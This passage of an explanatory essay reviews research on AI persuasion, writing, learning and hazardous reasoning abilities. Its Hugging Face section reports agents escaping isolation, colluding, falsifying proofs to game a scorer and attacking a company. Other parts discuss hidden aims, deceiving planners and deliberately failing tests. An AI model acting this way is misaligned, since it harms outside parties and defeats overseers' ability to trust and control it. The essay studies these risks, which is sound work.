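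The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is clear. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond typed conversations with strangers and small donations from an unexpected bonus.

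The effects on opinion mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

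### Whether reasoning or information persuades

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models' averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the models' lead, Hackenburg and colleagues first helped the debaters and then restricted the models.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the model and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

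The researchers then limited the models to human speed and length, with a delay of about 92 seconds and about 55 words per message. The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (plus or minus about 1.6). The restricted models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants rated their arguments as weaker and reported learning less from them. The researchers conclude that the models had won mainly by supplying more information more quickly.

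Models lost their lead over debaters when both sides wrote short messages, which is evidence against the idea that models persuade because they are better at abstract reasoning. One person arguing for lower speed limits in towns might list eight statistics about accidents, while another might give one statistic and explain why it answers the objection that journeys would take longer. If models were much better than debaters at the second kind of argument, they should have kept some of their lead in short messages. However, a 55-word limit leaves less room for explanations as well as facts, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

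The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Judging from the reported increase, the debaters made only about three claims per conversation before coaching and four to five afterwards, yet they matched restricted models that made about 12. Perhaps the debaters chose or explained their claims better. Selecting facts that support a position and answer the other person's last message also takes some composition. A more direct test would give two groups the same facts and explain to only one group how those facts support the conclusion.

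In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on information. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

### Persuasive claims that are wrong

If persuasion depends on the amount of information, false information can persuade people too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

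Of the eight persuasion strategies tested, using facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, so these results from conversations probably overstate how persuasive a model's essay would be.

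Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall in the conditions that persuaded people most. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one across all conditions.

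Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the errors are a side effect of producing so much information and don't themselves make a model more persuasive. When they told a Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed an effect of false claims on persuasion.

Participants are unlikely to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied. Like the readers who trusted longer explanations more but were no better at judging them, participants seem to have responded to the amount of information rather than its accuracy.

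### Whose opinion an essay expresses

People who write with a model may present its opinions as their own. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it for less than 40% of the text or not at all, and the rest relied on it heavily.

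The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users of the model than among people without it. If 40% of the essays written without the model were neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

The researchers infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey what they thought. That may be true, but these people chose to rely on the model, and people with no firm opinion about money may be more likely to do so. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with the 45 who didn't would remove this problem, although including the light users would make any effect harder to detect.

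Another part of the study avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions made small changes in different directions, while the models' revisions made larger changes in a common direction. The researchers measured these changes by converting each text into a list of numbers that reflects style as well as meaning, so some of the shift may be only a change of tone.

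Other changes clearly affected the argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to edit only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The new sentence is fluent, but its reason now counts against its conclusion.

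Model-written text may also affect professional judgements. One study took about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference and compared two reviews of each, one that a detector classified as human-written and one that it classified as model-written. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the others. The study's abstract describes the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3. Model-written reviews also commented less often on clarity and more often on reproducibility. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may differ from those who don't, so the model may not have caused the whole difference.

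### What writers remember and learn

In September 2026, the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo gave two groups of university students, one using AI and one not, 30 minutes to write an essay on what a democracy should do when experts and the majority disagree. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Students get AI boost in writing, blow to recall*, a panel of five experts gave the AI group's essays an average of 81.6 points and the other group's 68.8. The students then took a comprehension test, with tasks such as rewriting a key sentence and listing their evidence in order. The AI group scored 66.9 and the other group 82.9. More than half of the AI users could not recall their essay's final sentence, while everyone in the other group could.

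Korea JoongAng Daily doesn't report how many students took part or how the newspaper divided them into groups, so readers can't judge whether chance or earlier ability explains the gap. One panel member said polished essays made him suspect AI, so he may not have marked them blind in practice. The comprehension tasks also tested memory of the essay more than knowledge of the subject. People naturally remember fewer of the sentences they didn't write, but the students may still have learned something about democracy.

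Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested knowledge of the subject directly. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some students, chosen at random, could use AI. Everyone then took a test, and about a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, all without help.

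Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group led by 3.9 points, with the other group averaging 50.0%, and the essays they wrote without AI also received somewhat better marks, but neither later difference was quite statistically significant. More students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules of the first test, and the researchers estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the gain on that test. Unlike many model-written stories, the AI group's essays were no more alike than the other group's.

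The results varied with how students used AI. Most users asked it to explain things, but 9% had it do the work for them. Graders rated this group's first essays 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were slightly worse than the other students'. However, this group was probably only six or seven people, and they chose to use AI this way.

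Contractor and Reyes review six other experiments that provide stronger evidence. Researchers randomly chose some learners to guide towards using the same AI tool for learning, for example by giving them a tutor that withheld answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of the six experiments, the guided students did better on later tests.

### When help replaces learning

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in Stanford University's November 2026 review of 52 causal studies of AI in education. AI seems more likely to help students when it explains material, guides practice or comments on their work than when it does the work for them, though neither use has consistent effects. The March edition, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, covered 20 studies and found that students' gains can weaken or disappear when they have to work without AI.

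One study in the new review shows how AI might replace practice in ordinary schoolwork. On an online mathematics platform, students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but problems with graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on text problems fell relative to graph problems. So did their performance on text problems in supervised tests, where using a chatbot was harder. The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, but a general decline in effort would not easily explain why the results for the two kinds of problem diverged.

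Something similar may happen in creative work. EdexLive describes a separate Stanford experiment in which Brazilian middle-school students did two creative tasks with different levels of access to AI. Those who had used AI for the first task lost their advantage when the researchers took the AI away. Students who had relied on it most then did worse than those who had never used it.

Students don't always learn more when a chatbot withholds the answer. In one study, Turkish high-school students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on an exam than those whose AI tutor gave only hints. In another, American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers supplied the guidance in the Turkish tutor, while a model generated the hints in the American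 study. The quality of the guidance may therefore matter more than whether a student has to wait for the answer.

Most of the new studies involved college students or other adults, and many are not yet peer-reviewed. The American studies that found lasting gains tested students again only three days to a week later, so they can't show whether several years of writing with a model would make someone better or worse at building an argument alone.

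## Why these abilities are ranked as the most consequential and hazardous

People who call these abilities the most hazardous usually mean much larger harms than a student being unable to recall their own essay. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, defines severe harms as those large enough to significantly harm humanity. This excludes anything that happens regularly, such as fatal car crashes. Several arguments connect essays, analogies, step-by-step reasoning and stories to harms or benefits on that scale, but some are much better supported than others.

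### Abilities that serve every field

Weighing evidence, working through an unfamiliar problem and combining many documents into one account are useful in almost any office, laboratory or court, so an improvement in these abilities affects many fields at once. A program that reads X-rays, by contrast, is useful mainly to radiologists.

These abilities also make models more useful for causing harm, and developers can't easily separate harmful uses from the rest. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found ways to make it discuss any topic, which gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. Removing a dangerous ability from a model would solve this problem, but according to Shah and colleagues, nobody has found a reliable way to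 do it, and attempts may also damage useful abilities.

These abilities are useful in every field, which is a good reason to call them consequential but a weaker reason to call them the most hazardous. Arithmetic is also useful in every field, and that doesn't make it hazardous. How much a general ability changes a field depends on what was limiting that field. A model might write an excellent plan for a new clinic in an hour, but the clinic would still need a building and nurses.

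### Abilities that nobody has tested for

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a model's average error falls predictably as developers add data, computation and parameters, which makes it easier to justify paying for a larger model. But its specific abilities are much harder to predict, much as tomorrow's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average. One of their examples is the jump in GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. They warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, and that even a model's developers might not know most of what it can do.

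Strict marking can create or exaggerate such jumps, so the arithmetic scores alone are weak evidence of sudden danger. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability won't jump far if computation and research effort grow gradually, which they use to justify preparing only for the next few increases in scale. Even if this assumption holds, a single dangerous skill could improve steeply while the average over many skills rises smoothly. Gradual progress in general ability could also be fast, since the assumption sets no limit on how quickly computation and research effort grow.

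Combinations of skills are a more serious difficulty for testers, because even a list of 101 skills contains about 79 million sets of five. Testing a random sample does set a limit on the risk. If none of n randomly chosen tasks produces a dangerous answer, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3/n

After 3,000 harmless answers, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 in a million requests. This limit also holds only if users' requests resemble those in the test, but someone who wants a dangerous answer will search for a combination that produces one.

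This argument applies in particular to composition, the ability to combine skills. A model that combines skills can do things that testers would miss if they checked each skill separately.

Tests also become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, the test can't measure how much more any of them can do.

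### Whether serious harm takes long reasoning

Another argument is that a model would need these abilities to cause serious harm without a person directing it. Balesni and colleagues refer to "the complex multi-step reasoning required to inflict serious harms", citing Shah and colleagues. A model acting alone would have to find out what it can reach, choose its steps, recover when one fails and avoid attracting attention. If it must write this reasoning down, overseers can read it and have a chance to stop the model. Balesni and colleagues therefore studied whether models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning. They suggest that a better test of oversight would have agents attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

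Shah and colleagues are more cautious about what such harm requires. They write that to pursue a hidden aim, a model has to understand its situation, see that gaining power or hiding its aim would help, and act subtly enough to escape notice. But it might see the benefit intuitively, without reasoning it out. In one hypothetical case, an AI system helping to plan a city aims to give every neighbourhood the same layout. It persuades the planners, invents polls showing public support, and hides complaints. To keep this up, the system would need good arguments and a false account that stayed consistent as new facts came in.

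Shah and colleagues also describe a harm that takes very little reasoning, in which a system running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, causing a blackout. They think such mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or models with harmful aims, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering can prevent most of them. The premise about long reasoning is therefore plausible for deliberate harm in the face of resistance, but not for harm in general, since one bad command may be enough if a machine will carry out any command it receives.

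### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. An agent here is a model that can use software and work on a task for hours or days. The best public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

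OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and obtain a piece of text as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in the attack.

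Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. They expected the automatic scorer to check their records and reject such a proof, so they spent days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that accepted them divided the work further. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even given a long time.

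According to the agents' written reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the shared project and were inclined to help other agents. In every case the investigators saw where the agents discussed falsifying their records, they said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Written reasoning can omit causes, but here the stated motive fits what the agents did.

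The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the proof. Much of their elaborate work was meant to get past this nonexistent check, but the attack on Hugging Face was real. A model can therefore do damage through long, organised reasoning even when the reasoning starts from a false belief.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they used about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators suspect that its summaries were too charitable. The other 95% were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well the company's safeguards had worked.

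The attack required planning, division of labour and recovery from failure over several days, so it supports the view that deliberate harm by models acting alone depends on multi-step reasoning. It also required a gap in the agents' isolation, login details left exposed online, and enough computing budget for some agents to run for days. The same models couldn't have attacked anyone from a chat window without tools. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. That seems fair, but the incident can't show how much of the danger came from the agents' ability and how much from their access. To separate the two, researchers would have to give weaker agents the same access in a closed copy of the system.

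The agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions, but they made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, which discussed the cheating openly. This is encouraging in one respect, because someone reading the chains of thought at the time could have seen what was happening, if they could keep up with so much text.

### Models that do research

If models can do AI research, they could help build better models, which would then do better research. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that this loop will greatly speed up progress and leave people little time to notice and fix problems. This may be the best reason to rank reasoning above other abilities, because a model that improved AI research could indirectly improve every other ability.

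AI companies offer some evidence that the loop has begun. Anthropic says Claude writes about 80% of the company's code, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

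Writing 80% of the code is not the same as doing 80% of the research. The Next Web reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law. If a share f of a project becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes half the time in a project, and a model makes it ten times as fast. The whole project is then only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the model wrote the code instantly, the project would be only twice as fast unless the other half also got shorter.

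Anthropic's figures come from measuring its own product. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that well-calibrated answers are difficult to get from surveys about how much AI helps with research. But METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. So doubts about the company's measurements aren't a reason to dismiss the risk.

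### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report an independent test. They gave an agent the research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The findings were not public, so the agents could not have looked them up or learned them in training.

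Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' own authors graded the results on the conference's 1-to-6 scale. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Humans only repaired a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

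The agents did much worse at deciding what to investigate and what their evidence showed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". An essay writer can make the same mistake by treating three failed bus routes as proof that a town can't support public transport.

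The agents could have a copy of the model review their drafts, but it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more convincing.

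The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind conference review has serious problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, given the low grades and specific criticisms. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also had similar failures. But two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at research, and newer models may do better.

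Kirgis and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions. Much of that progress comes from improving a number that a program can measure, such as training speed, and agents have already beaten experts at some of these tasks. If such tasks are enough, the loop could speed up even if agents still can't write an acceptable conference paper.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

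People might also use these abilities to do harm they couldn't do alone. Developers worry especially about biology, because language models do better than experts on some tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do practical work.

In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks related to producing a virus. They received safety training and a lesson in using language models, but no help with the tasks. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters don't explain the result.

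Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The estimated success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, and the data are compatible with values from about 0.25 to more than 2.5 times.

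Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of people without models. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

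At least two things seem to explain why good test scores didn't produce a larger benefit. Participants had to work with their hands, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes in the most technical planning and often recommended the wrong materials. Better models could make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't improve participants' manual skill. The trial is reassuring about beginners in 2025, but the models it tested are now more than a year old, so its results don't put an upper limit on how much current models could help beginners, let alone trained biologists.

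### Adoption and control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that a model's effects depend more on how people adopt and control it than on its ability. A model might be able to decide which patients a hospital should admit, but it affects nobody until the hospital uses it. Even then, the hospital can limit it to giving advice or let a person overrule it.

The slow spread of a technology can reduce both its benefits and its risks. Limiting a system's permissions is also practical, because a hospital can change them today but can't make its model less capable. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest giving models well-defined tasks and limited resources. They point out that finding a cure for a disease takes deep expertise but rarely requires a system that acts entirely on its own. They expect some resistance to these limits, since people need time to check plans and approve actions.

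But control depends partly on ability. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but they were capable enough to find a way around the barrier. A restriction that works on one model may fail on the next. Better models can also improve control, for example by monitoring other models at a scale that people can't match. Whether ability or control matters more may therefore depend on which improves faster, and on whether companies use the controls they have.

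This also makes the word "most" hard to interpret. If an attack needs both a capable model and network access, removing either one prevents it, so it makes little sense to ask which is more dangerous in general. It is more useful to ask which is changing and which someone can still restrict.

### Tools that don't need general reasoning

Some hazardous systems have none of the four abilities. A program can copy a person's voice for a scam call without understanding the words. In 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that most publicly known misuse of AI involved manipulating information, such as through impersonation and faked images of politicians. Ganguli and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It calculates a score from a fixed list of facts about the person and their criminal record, and can't write an argument for that score. The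 news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for people arrested in one Florida county and found them inaccurate and racially biased.

Specialised tools can also exceed human ability in a narrow field. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, though it can't explain its predictions in writing. A similar tool built to find more dangerous variants of a biological agent could be hazardous without any general reasoning. It would need a skilled user, but the danger could come from combining it with a language model, which might supply some of the missing skill by choosing the tool and interpreting its results.

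### Why safety frameworks set thresholds by field

The largest developers have frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer should add protections, such as guarding the model's weights more closely or limiting who can use it. Shah and colleagues list fields of ability drawn from these policies and from an international scientific report. Their list includes cybersecurity, biology, persuasion and AI research, but not reasoning.

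To set a threshold, a developer starts with a particular harm and asks who might cause it, what they would do and which abilities they would need from a model. The developer then chooses tasks that test those abilities and decides what score should trigger protection. This procedure gives no obvious threshold for reasoning in general, because working out a cheesemaker's ferry timetable and planning an attack on a power station both take several steps of reasoning, but only the attack calls for restrictions.

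Protections also restrict legitimate users. A limit on reasoning would affect doctors and engineers as much as attackers, while a limit on certain biology questions affects far fewer people. AI research has its own threshold because an experiment on training methods, even if it harms nobody directly, could speed up the development of models that are dangerous in the other fields.

Shah and colleagues describe something close to a general threshold for models that may have harmful aims of their own. Testers would check whether a model understands its situation, sees the advantage of hiding its aims and can act without being noticed. If it fails these tests, they have some reason to think it couldn't carry out a hidden plan in any field, including ones they hadn't considered. But a model will probably pass these tests before it can cause any particular severe harm, so developers would still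 need to test it in each field. A model might also deliberately fail the tests.

Setting thresholds by field therefore doesn't mean that developers consider reasoning unimportant. But these thresholds can miss risks that combine fields. For example, a criminal might use a model to write a convincing phone script and then help with a fairly simple computer break-in, even though the model is below the thresholds for both persuasion and cybersecurity. Testers would probably catch this only if they had already thought of that combination.
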